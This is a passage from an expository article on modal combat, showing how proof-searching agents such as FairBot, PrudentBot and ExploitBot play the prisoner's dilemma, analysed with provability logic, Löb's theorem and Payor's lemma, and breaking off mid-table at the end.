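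One can use such a procedure to check a single entry in the table of moves. For FairBot against itself, let p stand for its cooperation and submit the formula

(p ↔ □p) ∧ □(p ↔ □p) → p.

The condition requires FairBot's equation to hold at a world and at all the worlds it sees. GL proves that this condition implies p, so FairBot cooperates. If ¬p, for defection, replaced p, the implication would fail in a model with one world, which sees nothing and where p is true. To check a move that is D only from height n, one adds ¬□^n⊥ to the condition and uses ¬p as the conclusion. These formulas contain variables, so deciding them is in principle the hard problem again, but for the four standard agents they are only a line or two long.

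Berns's Lean library *ModalAgents* deals with the 2014 agents directly but, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, it has no evaluator, so it can't compute the result of a match between two given agents. The HOL Light procedure decides formulas automatically, but someone first has to translate the match into a formula and propose an outcome. Neither is a machine-checked version of the whole procedure above, which takes two agents' definitions and returns their moves.

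Once proof searches have a length limit, there is no such table to fill in. A program could in principle complete its search, since there are only finitely many proofs up to a given length, but this would take far too long in practice. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers nine such programs in Lean, with manually written proofs of how they play against one another. Duclaux and colleagues also prove the outcomes pair by pair, in about 159,000 lines of Lean code, most of it written by AI agents over about two months.

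Even so, two pairs in the main set of eight programs remain undecided. In both, one program has to prove within its own length limit that another program's search fails. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open question about how long proofs of consistency must be. PrudentBot avoids the unlimited version of this problem by using PA+1, but the only remedy for a program with a length limit is a larger limit.

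## Proving an outcome by hand

A table of heights shows what two agents do. A proof also shows which parts of their definitions the outcome depends on, so it can cover opponents that a table can't, including programs that aren't modal agents.

### Löb's theorem and two FairBots

If FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, the equation is p ↔ □p, and cooperation follows immediately from Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues consider it incidental that the two agents are identical here, and give a second proof for FairBots that different people might have written. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

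1. By the two definitions, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Together these give □A ∧ □B → A ∧ B.
3. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Line 1 uses only the fact that each agent cooperates if it finds a proof, not that it defects otherwise. Suppose a program K cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with K, and also whenever the opponent's code has an even number of characters. K isn't a modal agent, so the algorithm can't evaluate it. But PA proves both implications in line 1 for K and FairBot, so they cooperate regardless of the length of FairBot's code. A DefectBot whose code has an even number of characters can still exploit K.

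When PrudentBot plays itself, PA proves that the second test succeeds, which leaves PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), and Löb's theorem finishes the proof as before.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a large language model read an opponent's program and write one in response. They use this argument about FairBot and Löb's theorem to explain how programs that read each other can cooperate, and work through the prisoner's dilemma in an appendix. The theorem motivates their method, but their programs don't search for proofs, so it doesn't guarantee that any two of them will cooperate.

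### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. His lemma is:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof has six steps. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) states each step in words. It lets x mean "everyone in the group cooperates" and reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does.

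| | Formula | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | propositional logic | a group that cooperates is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | from 1 | if it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption | if it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | from 2 and 3 | the group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | from 4 | it is verifiably trustworthy |
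| 6 | x | from 3 and 5 | it cooperates |

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so anyone who can apply Payor's lemma could instead stop at line 4 and apply Löb's theorem. The lemma therefore proves nothing new about PA, but its proof is simpler. It needs only the facts that PA proves □φ whenever it proves φ and that proofs can be combined, whereas the proof of Löb's theorem also needs the self-referential sentence L and the law □φ → □□φ.

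The lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out, but Löb's theorem does not. For example, if □ means "it is necessarily true that", then □x → x is a law for every x, so Löb's theorem would make every sentence provable, even ⊥. Payor's lemma avoids this problem because its hypothesis is harder to meet. This is why some people hope to use it for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, although the 2023 post now opens with an author's note calling its framing somewhat confused.

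In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) adds that both results work in reverse. If PA proves x, then it proves any implication that ends in x, including the hypothesis of each result.

### Groups of agents

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, applies the lemma to groups. Take three agents, let A, B and C say that each of them cooperates, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. Each agent cooperates if it can prove □E → E, so PA proves

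□(□E → E) → A

and the same for B and C. Together the three lines give □(□E → E) → E, and by Payor's lemma PA proves E. The agents may even use different extensions of PA, in which case □E means that all of their systems prove E. Nothing depends on there being three agents, so one proof covers groups of every size, whereas a table covers only one group at a time.

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this approach and about 18 for one that goes through Löb's theorem. Most of the 18 lines prove Löb's theorem itself, so if we take the theorem as known, this approach saves almost no lines. For example, suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove E. Then □E → A, □E → B and □E → C give □E → E, and Löb's theorem gives E.

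Critch also presents the approach as a way to build unexploitable agents without Löb's theorem. The proof that the group cooperates doesn't need the theorem, but the proof that its members are unexploitable does. Suppose the first agent cooperates exactly if it can prove □E → E, and the third is DefectBot. Then E is provably false, and the first agent's test becomes □(□⊥ → ⊥), so it cooperates exactly if PA proves its own consistency. Proving that it defects requires Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is a special case of Löb's.

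A commenter on the post noticed another form of the same danger. If an agent proved that E has *no* proof, □E → E would follow trivially, so the agent would pass the test and cooperate for a very bad reason. This never happens, but only because PA can't prove of any sentence that it has no proof.

### Assuming defection and looking for a contradiction

A different kind of proof uses possible worlds. We assume that an agent defects at some world and write down what else must hold at that world and at the worlds accessible from it. If these requirements lead to a contradiction, the agent can't defect.

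*How to read tableaux* (2026) explains a formal version of this method, the tableau, in which one writes the requirements in a column and splits the column into branches when there are several cases. Each branch is a case in the argument. This is easy to confuse with branching in a frame, where one world sees two others that don't see each other.

The same writer had used the method in March 2026 in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. The post considers a "Payorian FairBot", which uses Payor's condition for cooperating. If P and Q say that two such agents cooperate with each other, then

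P ↔ □(□P → Q)

Q ↔ □(□Q → P).

Suppose that P is false at a world u. The search then goes as follows:

| World | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| u | P is false | assumption |
| v, which u sees | □P is true and Q is false | □(□P → Q) is false at u |
| w, which v sees | □Q is true and P is false | □(□Q → P) is false at v |
| w | P is true | □P is true at v |

P can't be both true and false at w, so P is true at every world of every frame where the two definitions hold throughout. Since PA proves the definitions, it also proves P, and by symmetry it proves Q. Sam Eisenstat had already proved Payor's lemma in much the same way in a comment on Critch's post.

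This proof fits the post's picture of worlds as players imagining each other. At v, the first agent simulates its opponent, assuming there is a proof that the first agent cooperates. At w, the simulated opponent does the same in return. The contradiction appears two worlds below the start, which seemed like the right depth to the author. For the original FairBot, the author had to add Löb's sentence L by hand and go four worlds down.

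These numbers depend on how one searches. With the original definitions, P ↔ □Q and Q ↔ □P, the simplest search never ends, because if P is false at one world then Q is false at another, P is false at a third, and so on. But frames for GL have no endless paths, so if either agent defects anywhere, there is a world where one of them defects and neither defects at any world below it. Both boxes are true at that world, so both agents cooperate there, a contradiction. This proof doesn't need L and uses only one world. The author would rather not rule out an outcome because it would take an infinite discussion, but that is a preference about explanations, and the original match is no deeper than the new one.

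### Proofs of defection

Defection is harder to prove with this method. Let Q be the statement that DefectBot cooperates, which is false at every world, and take the original FairBot, P ↔ □Q. To prove that FairBot defects, we assume that P is true at u. Then Q is true at every world u sees. Since Q is false everywhere, u sees no worlds, and the search ends without a contradiction.

A failed search is still useful because it produces a counter-model, which here is world 0 of the chain. If we add ¬□⊥ at u, then some world must be accessible from u, and Q is both true and false there. This contradiction gives us a proof in PA+1 that FairBot defects.

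The Payorian condition makes this proof longer, although it shortened the proof of cooperation. If P is true at u, then □P → Q is true at every world u sees. By consistency, u sees some world v. Q is false at v, so □P is also false there, and v sees a world w where P is false. So w sees a world where □P is true and Q is false. But u also sees that world, so □P → Q must be true there, which is a contradiction.

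### The new FairBot is the old one

The July 2026 follow-up *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot* gives a short derivation. Suppose PA proves P ↔ □(□P → Q).

- If PA proves Q, then it proves □P → Q, which is weaker. So □Q → P.
- Now suppose P. P is equivalent to a boxed sentence, and whatever PA proves, it proves that it proves. So P → □P, and by the same law P → □□P. This means that PA proves □P. It also proves □P → Q, since that is what P says. So it proves Q, and P → □Q.

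Hence P ↔ □Q, which is FairBot's definition. Payor had already given this argument in a comment on Critch's post, as part of a proof that nobody can exploit the agent. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem.

The other direction uses Löb's theorem. Given P ↔ □Q, we want P ↔ □(□P → Q), so we have to show that □Q is equivalent to □(□□Q → Q). From left to right this is trivial. From right to left, if PA proves □□Q → Q, then it also proves □Q → Q, because it proves □Q → □□Q. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves Q.

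This explains why the Payorian proof of cooperation was so easy. In a world that sees only itself, which GL forbids, two original FairBots can both defect, because P, Q, □P and □Q can all be false. Two Payorian FairBots can't both defect there. If □P is false, then □P → Q is true, so P's condition is met and P has to be true. The new condition therefore excludes mutual defection even where Löb's axiom fails. In PA, where the axiom holds, both conditions define the same agent, but Löb's theorem is now needed to prove that equivalence instead of to prove cooperation. The author makes a similar point in the comments and says that a weaker logic seems to be enough for working out matches once the equivalence is proved.

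The new wording may still describe choosing better. On a personal website, Payor describes the idea as doing X when one can prove that the outcome will be good if one chooses X. That is closer to how people think about decisions than "cooperate if the opponent provably cooperates". But → in these formulas only rules out the case where the first part is true and the second is false, so it doesn't mean that the agent's choice causes anything.

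### Where intuition fails and the table doesn't

The discussion under the March post also produced two new agents, and both of them go wrong in ways that a table reveals at once. The author wanted a PrudentBot that didn't mention DefectBot. It would simulate its opponent twice, once assuming a proof that it cooperates and once assuming a proof that it defects, and cooperate if the opponent did the same as itself in both cases:

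P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬Q).

The author had no time to work out this agent's matches on paper, and later noticed that the need for consistency assumptions seemed fatal to it. At height 0 every boxed formula is true, including □P and □¬P, so the first test requires the opponent to cooperate at height 0 and the second requires it to defect. One of the tests must fail, so the agent defects from height 1 on against every opponent, even a copy of itself.

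Adding ¬□⊥ to the second test, as PrudentBot does, removes the conflict, but the test can then never fail, because the agent still cooperates at height 0 and so □¬P is false at every greater height. The agent is therefore reduced to FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot.

Another commenter proposed SharkBot, which keeps the Payorian condition but also refuses to cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates while SharkBot provably defects:

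P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ ¬□(□¬P ∧ Q).

The commenter was fairly sure that SharkBot would cooperate with itself and with FairBot. Against FairBot, Q ↔ □P, and the table is:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(□P → Q) | true | true | true | true |
| □(□¬P ∧ Q) | true | true | false | false |
| SharkBot | D | D | C | C |
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |

SharkBot cooperates and FairBot defects, so SharkBot gets 0 points. Two SharkBots both defect.

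The derivation of P ↔ □Q fails for SharkBot because it relies on P → □P, which holds if P is equivalent to a boxed sentence. SharkBot's formula also contains a negated box, so SharkBot can cooperate without PA being able to prove it. Then □P is false, so □P → Q is true whatever the opponent does, and the Payorian condition doesn't protect SharkBot from exploitation. If SharkBot's first test were □Q, it would be unexploitable whatever other tests its designer added, because it could cooperate only after proving that its opponent does.

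## Agents that reason in different proof systems

So far, every FairBot has searched for proofs in PA, and only PrudentBot has used a stronger theory, for one of its two tests. But two programmers who write FairBots separately might choose different theories. One might add the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other might add a false axiom by mistake. The algorithm can handle these cases because GL's single box can express provability in many theories besides PA.

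### Other theories with the same box

Suppose a programmer adds an axiom A to PA. If the new theory proves φ, then PA proves A → φ, because the same proof works in PA with A as an assumption. Conversely, if PA proves A → φ, the new theory proves φ, since A is one of its axioms. So □(A → φ) means that PA plus A proves φ.

If A is ¬□^n⊥, this is the formula for PA+n. If A is □⊥, the formula becomes □(□⊥ → φ), and the theory is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, which Barasz and colleagues write as PA+¬Con(PA). The added axiom is false but, as we saw, causes no contradiction.

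On the chain, A → φ is automatically true wherever A is false, so only the heights where A is true count:

| Theory | "The theory proves φ" | Heights that count |
|---|---|---|
| PA | □φ | all |
| PA+1 | □(¬□⊥ → φ) | 1 and above |
| PA+n | □(¬□^n⊥ → φ) | n and above |
| PA+¬Con(PA) | □(□⊥ → φ) | only 0 |

Whether a boxed formula is true at a given height still depends only on what is true at lower heights. At height 5, for example, a search in PA+2 succeeds if φ is true at heights 2, 3 and 4.

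Let FBₙ be the FairBot that searches in PA+n, and FB* the one that searches in PA+¬Con(PA):

FBₙ(X) ↔ □(¬□^n⊥ → X(FBₙ))

FB*(X) ↔ □(□⊥ → X(FB*))

FB₀ is the original FairBot. All of these are modal agents of rank 0, because the opponent's move is still inside a box and there are no third parties.

The method works for any theory that adds finitely many axioms to PA, as long as each axiom is a closed formula of GL. It doesn't work for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because no formula of GL expresses "ZFC proves φ".

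### FairBots that disagree about mathematics

Here are two matches between FairBots that use different theories:

| Move | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB₀ against FB₁ | C | C | C |
| FB₁ against FB₀ | C | C | C |
| FB₁ against FB* | C | C | C |
| FB* against FB₁ | C | C | C |

At height 0 every search succeeds, so all the agents cooperate. FB₁ ignores its opponent's move at height 0 and FB* checks only that move, but neither ever finds a defection. FB₁ and FB* therefore cooperate, even though their theories contradict each other on whether PA is consistent.

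Barasz and colleagues give a condition that explains this. Two FairBots cooperate if Löb's theorem holds for some theory S, both FairBots' theories prove everything S proves, and S proves that they do. In the matches above, S is PA. Let A and B be the statements that the first and second FairBot cooperate. If PA proves B, then so does the first FairBot's theory, and the first FairBot cooperates. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □B → A, and likewise □A → B. Löb's theorem then gives A ∧ B, as it did for two FairBots over PA.

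The condition doesn't depend on what else the two theories prove, so it also covers theories that GL's box can't express. A FairBot that searches in ZFC cooperates with FB₀, FB₁ and FB*, because ZFC proves everything that PA proves, and PA can prove this.

### Cooperating on the strength of a false axiom

FB* cooperates with other FairBots, but it isn't safe. Let N be the agent that cooperates with everyone if PA is inconsistent, and otherwise with no one:

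N(X) ↔ □⊥.

PA is consistent, so N always defects. But PA+¬Con(PA) has □⊥ as an axiom, so it proves that N cooperates, and FB* acts on this proof:

| Move | 0 | 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| N against FB* | C | D |
| FB* against N | C | C |

FB* gets 0 points and N gets 3. A programmer who tested FB* only against DefectBot would miss the problem, because FB* defects in that game. DefectBot defects even at height 0, where N cooperates.

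N is an artificial opponent, but TrollBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, also exploits FB*. TrollBot's move against FB* is □□⊥, so it cooperates at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2 up. FB* cooperates because its move depends only on what TrollBot does at height 0. Any agent whose formula is a single box, or several boxes joined by "and", cooperates at height 0, so FB* cooperates with all such agents, whatever their actual moves are.

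The usual argument that FairBot is unexploitable assumes that everything FairBot proves is true. Consistency isn't enough, since PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves a false statement. If PA is sound, every PA+n is too, so every FBₙ is unexploitable.

FB₀ and FB₁ are still different agents. Let M be the agent that cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent:

M(X) ↔ ¬□⊥.

| Opponent | Its actual move | FB₀ | FB₁ | FB* |
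|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | D | D | D | C |
| M | C | D | C | D |

M always cooperates. PA+1 proves this but PA doesn't, so FB₁ cooperates with M while FB₀ defects. FB₀ gets 3 points against M because it can't prove that M cooperates, while FB₁ gets only 2 despite using the stronger theory. A reply to *Is there only one fairbot* lists FB₁ among the agents showing that FairBot isn't the only unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself.

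### Why PrudentBot can't use PA for both tests

Let PBₙ be the version of PrudentBot that searches in PA+n, instead of PA+1, for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot:

PBₙ(X) ↔ □X(PBₙ) ∧ □(¬□^n⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

PrudentBot is PB₁. PB₀, which uses PA for both tests, defects against FairBot and against itself:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
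| PB₀ against FairBot | C | D | D |
| FairBot against PB₀ | C | C | D |
| PB₀ against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PB₀ against PB₀ | C | D | D |

Both opponents cooperate with DefectBot at height 0, so PB₀'s second test fails from height 1.

PB₀ defects against every modal agent. All boxes are true at height 0, so a modal agent makes the same move against every opponent there. PB₀'s first test requires the opponent to cooperate with PB₀ at height 0, and its second requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot at height 0, so no modal agent can pass both. PB₀ does cooperate with a program that compares source code and cooperates only with the exact text of PB₀, because PA can prove from the program's code that it cooperates with PB₀ and defects against DefectBot.

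PB₁ avoids the conflict because its second test ignores height 0. This works only if the assumption that PA is consistent is inside the box. If the assumption were in front, as in ¬□⊥ → □¬X(DB), the test would be the same as PB₀'s from height 1 up, where ¬□⊥ is true, and FairBot would still fail it. The new PrudentBot proposed in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* had the same problem, because it needed consistency at the worlds the starting world sees, not just at the starting world.

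### Raising the test to a stronger theory

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, but not with a FairBot that searches in PA+1:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB₁ against DefectBot | C | C | D | D |
| PB₁ against FB₁ | C | C | D | D |
| FB₁ against PB₁ | C | C | C | D |

FB₁ cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □(¬□⊥ → ⊥) holds, which is equivalent to □□⊥. Proving that FB₁ defects therefore requires proving ¬□□⊥, which states that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so FB₁ fails PrudentBot's second test and PrudentBot defects. FB₁ then can't prove that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too.

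The remedy is to use PB₂, which looks for the second proof in PA+2:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB₁ against DefectBot | C | C | D | D |
| PB₂ against FB₁ | C | C | C | C |
| FB₁ against PB₂ | C | C | C | C |

FB₁ defects against DefectBot at every height from 2 up, so it passes the new test, and FB₁ and PB₂ cooperate with each other. PB₂ also cooperates with E, the two-box FairBot that PrudentBot defects against, because E's move against DefectBot is the same formula as FB₁'s, □□⊥.

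In general, FBₖ cooperates with DefectBot up to height k and defects from height k+1 on. PBₙ therefore cooperates with FB₀ through FBₙ₋₁ but not with FBₙ. Each PBₙ, by contrast, cooperates with DefectBot only at height 0, so it passes the second test of every PrudentBot except PB₀.

Barasz and colleagues recommend the change because a much higher PA+n gives PrudentBot more potential partners without making it less safe. It stays safe because its first test is unchanged, but the change can lower its score. For example, a JustBot with two boxes cooperates with X if □□X(FB). It cooperates with both PB₁ and PB₂, because PA proves that they cooperate with FairBot. JustBot's move against DefectBot is □□⊥, so JustBot fails PB₁'s second test and passes PB₂'s. PB₁ therefore defects and gets 3 points, while PB₂ cooperates and gets 2. A stronger theory also lets PrudentBot find more opponents that deserve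 cooperation but would have cooperated anyway.

### An agent with a weak theory and a strong one

Hobson's forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* combines two theories in another way. Its agent considers only what the opponent does against the agent itself, and never mentions DefectBot. It has a weak theory W and a strong theory S, and follows three rules in order:

1. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, defect.
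2. Otherwise, if S proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

A commenter suggested the name ExploitBot. With PA for W and PA+1 for S, which is the post's own example, the formula is

XB(X) ↔ ¬□X(XB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X(XB)).

If S is sound, ExploitBot is unexploitable, since it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. Its matches go as follows:

| ExploitBot against | 0 | 1 | 2 and above | Opponent's actual move |
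|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBot | D | C | C | C |
| CooperateBot | D | D | D | C |
| DefectBot | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | D | D | D | D |

ExploitBot cooperates with itself, as the post states. At height 0 every search succeeds, including the weak one, so ExploitBot defects. PA therefore can't prove that ExploitBot cooperates with anyone, so each copy's weak search fails from height 1 on. The strong search skips height 0 and finds only cooperation at later heights, so it succeeds.

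Against the four standard agents, however, ExploitBot makes the same moves as DefectBot. With Howard's payoffs, it gets 6 points from them, while PrudentBot gets 8. Barasz and colleagues prove that no agent of rank 0 can both defect against CooperateBot and mutually cooperate with FairBot, so ExploitBot's designer had to give up one or the other.

The post's justification for avoiding DefectBot is that a real opponent might notice that a DefectBot had replaced PrudentBot's code, and might decide that this mattered more than the game. A commenter objected that nothing like this happens in the formal model, where asking what FairBot does against DefectBot means asking about a different match, not imagining that somebody has tampered with the present one.

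The same commenter also proposed the name EsotericBot, because the agent cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation isn't obvious. For example, M, which cooperates if PA is consistent, cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does. ExploitBot defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with M, only because PA can't prove that M cooperates.

### Does a stronger FairBot help?

The post says that ExploitBot cooperates with some FairBots. Commenters worked out that a FairBot over PA isn't one of them, and that a FairBot over a theory T would need T to prove that W is consistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so FB₁ looks like a suitable partner:

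| | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBot against FB₁ | D | D | D |
| FB₁ against ExploitBot | C | C | D |

Both still defect, even with a stronger T. Suppose ExploitBot and a FairBot over T did cooperate. The FairBot would then have found a proof in T. PA can check that proof, so PA can prove that the FairBot cooperates. But then ExploitBot's weak search succeeds, and ExploitBot defects. The same holds if W is Robinson arithmetic, a theory without induction that the post also suggests, because it can also check a given proof. The only exception among the post's examples is a W that proves nothing, which turns ExploitBot into an ordinary FairBot.

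The post also expects two ExploitBots with different theories to cooperate, if each one's strong theory can prove that the other's weak search fails. It leaves the technical details open but expects most sensible choices to work. Two copies that differ only in their strong theories do cooperate, for example if one uses PA+1 and the other PA+2. If the weak theories differ, they don't. Let both agents use PA+2 as the strong theory, but give one PA and the other PA+1 as the weak theory:

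| Weak theory of the agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | D | C | C | D |
| PA+1 | D | D | D | D |

PA+1 can prove that the other agent's weak search, in PA, fails, so within PA+1 that agent is equivalent to a FairBot that searches in PA+2. If it cooperated, PA+1 could prove that it did, and the agent with PA+1 as its weak theory would defect. Strengthening the strong theory only raises the height at which the defection occurs.

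For real programs, the post suggests that W and S could be the same theory, with a much larger limit on proof length for S. S could then check every proof within W's limit and so prove that the weak search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a larger limit is sometimes necessary, using a program called AntiBot. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so in a sound system the search fails and AntiBot defects. Every proof that AntiBot defects against itself is therefore longer than k symbols.

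Nobody knows how much larger the limit must be in general. This is related to the open question about the length of consistency proofs. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a system needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0, to prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues say it is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough.

### WaitFairBot

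With unlimited proofs, one can always find a theory in the tower strong enough to settle a given match. But an agent has to commit to its theories before it knows its opponent. Barasz and colleagues use this in one of their arguments against the idea of a best modal agent. For each number K, they define

WFB_K(X) ↔ ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → X(WFB_K)).

The first condition states that PA+K is consistent, and the second is the condition of a FairBot over PA+K. Since PA+K is consistent, the first condition doesn't change how WaitFairBot_K responds to a given move of its opponent at heights above K. The condition is false at heights 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone there, and its search first matters at height K+1. No theory weaker than PA+(K+1) in the tower can therefore prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with anyone.

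Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof, in a footnote, because the full version made the section too long. On the chain, the proof takes four steps. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and let n be a height such that X defects against DefectBot at n and every height above it. Suppose that K is at least n.

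1. Up to height K, WaitFairBot_K makes the same moves as DefectBot, against X and against all of X's third parties.
2. X's move at any height depends only on its opponent's moves at lower heights. So up to height K+1, X treats WaitFairBot_K exactly as it treats DefectBot. In particular, X defects at height K, because K is at least n.
3. The search of WaitFairBot_K looks at X's moves from height K up. It meets a defection at once, so it fails at height K+1 and at every greater height.
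4. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects at *every* height. Its moves are the same as DefectBot's throughout, so X defects too.

Step 2 is where X's formula has to be modal. A program that compared source code could recognise WaitFairBot_K by its text.

The result applies to the WaitFairBots themselves. WaitFairBot_K defects against DefectBot at every height because one of its two conditions always fails. So n is 0, and no WaitFairBot cooperates with another or with a copy of itself. If WaitFairBot_K searched in PA+(K+1) instead of PA+K, its search would ignore height K and it would cooperate with its copies. Agents that defect against DefectBot would still fail against this modified version for large K.

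CooperateBot achieves mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot, but DefectBot exploits it. An agent that wants to avoid this can still deal with any particular WaitFairBot by choosing a strong enough theory. For K = 1, PA+1 isn't enough but PA+2 is:

| Move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaitFairBot₁ against FB₁ | D | D | C | D |
| FB₁ against WaitFairBot₁ | C | C | D | D |
| WaitFairBot₁ against FB₂ | D | D | C | C |
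| FB₂ against WaitFairBot₁ | C | C | C | C |

FB₁'s search starts at height 1, where WaitFairBot₁ still defects, while FB₂'s starts at height 2, where WaitFairBot₁ has begun to cooperate. Likewise, a FairBot over PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_J for every J ≤ K, but not for any J > K.

One can also prove this by hand. Let F be the statement that the FairBot over PA+(K+1) cooperates, and W the statement that WaitFairBot_K cooperates. Suppose PA proves F. Then PA+K proves F, so WaitFairBot_K's proof search succeeds, and PA proves that it succeeds. The only other condition for W is an axiom of PA+(K+1), so PA+(K+1) proves W. The FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so F holds. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □F → F, and by Löb's theorem it proves F. Both agents therefore cooperate.

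This proof requires only that the FairBot's theory prove everything PA+(K+1) proves, and that PA can prove that it does. ZFC meets this requirement for every K, because it proves that each theory in the tower is consistent. A single FairBot over ZFC therefore cooperates with all the WaitFairBots and, if ZFC is sound, still defects against DefectBot. This doesn't contradict the result of Barasz and colleagues, because such a FairBot isn't a modal agent in their sense. But it has the same weakness against agents that cooperate only if ZFC is consistent. ZFC can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that such an agent cooperates.

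## How much reasoning a behaviour requires

Each step up to a stronger theory adds a box to an agent's formula, and PrudentBot also needs DefectBot as a third party. The two measures of an agent's complexity used here are its rank (layers of third parties) and its depth (nested boxes). For some behaviours, one can prove that no simpler agent can produce them.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

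Barasz and colleagues found the third parties in their definition a bit clunky and asked whether a carefully built agent could do without them. They wanted an agent that cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. They argue that many things in the world behave like CooperateBots and that nobody owes them cooperation. Their deliberately silly example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but won't, so it is technically cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody would infect their friends in return.

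Theorem 4.10 of the 2014 paper shows that if an agent X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. No agent of rank 0 can therefore have the desired behaviour of provably cooperating with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot.

Since X has no third parties, its move depends only on what its opponent does against X, so X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for some fully modalized φ.

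1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤).
2. FairBot's move against X is □X(FB), so X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)).
3. Suppose PA proves X(FB). It can check that proof, so it also proves □X(FB), which makes □X(FB) equivalent to ⊤.
4. Substituting ⊤ in line 2 gives X(FB) ↔ φ(⊤), so X(FB) is equivalent to X(CB). PA proves the former, so it proves the latter.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of X(FB), so the theorem covers every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot. Nesting more boxes in φ doesn't avoid the theorem, which holds for φ of any depth. But the theorem would be false if it required X(FB) only to be true, rather than provable in PA. The agent U, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates, has rank 0, defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot. PA can't prove that U cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects against U.

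One forum commenter blamed FairBot for this result, arguing that if FairBot's theory were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone and the sensible reply would be to defect. FairBot therefore punishes agents for defecting against an inconsistent FairBot. The chain supports this description. Let k be the lowest height at which a rank-0 agent X defects against CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with X at every height up to k, so at height k, X defects against FairBot just as it does against CooperateBot. FairBot then defects against X from height k+1 on. X loses FairBot's cooperation because of a single defection at a height that corresponds to a false assumption about PA.

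PrudentBot avoids the problem by also looking at how its opponent plays against DefectBot, where FairBot and CooperateBot differ from height 1 up.

### The sixteen simplest agents

*Is there only one fairbot* (2026) describes repeatedly arriving at FairBot from different definitions, and asks whether it is the only unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself. A commenter who had worked on the question with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, replied that FairBot is the only such agent at depth 1, but not at depth 2 or above. The answer is short enough to check by hand.

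Let Q say that the opponent cooperates with the agent. At depth 1, the only boxed formulas that matter are □Q, □¬Q and □⊥, and only four combinations of them are possible:

| Case | □⊥ | □Q | □¬Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | true | true | true |
| PA proves only Q | false | true | false |
| PA proves only ¬Q | false | false | true |
| PA proves neither | false | false | false |

We specify an agent of rank 0 and depth at most 1 by choosing one of two moves for each of the four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such agents. The top row applies only at height 0. In reality, one of the other three cases holds.

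An agent that cooperates when PA proves only ¬Q will cooperate with DefectBot. An agent that cooperates when PA proves neither will lose to N, whose formula is □⊥, because N defects and PA can't prove it. An unexploitable agent therefore defects in both cases, and its designer can choose only the other two moves:

| Formula | PA is inconsistent | PA proves only Q | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
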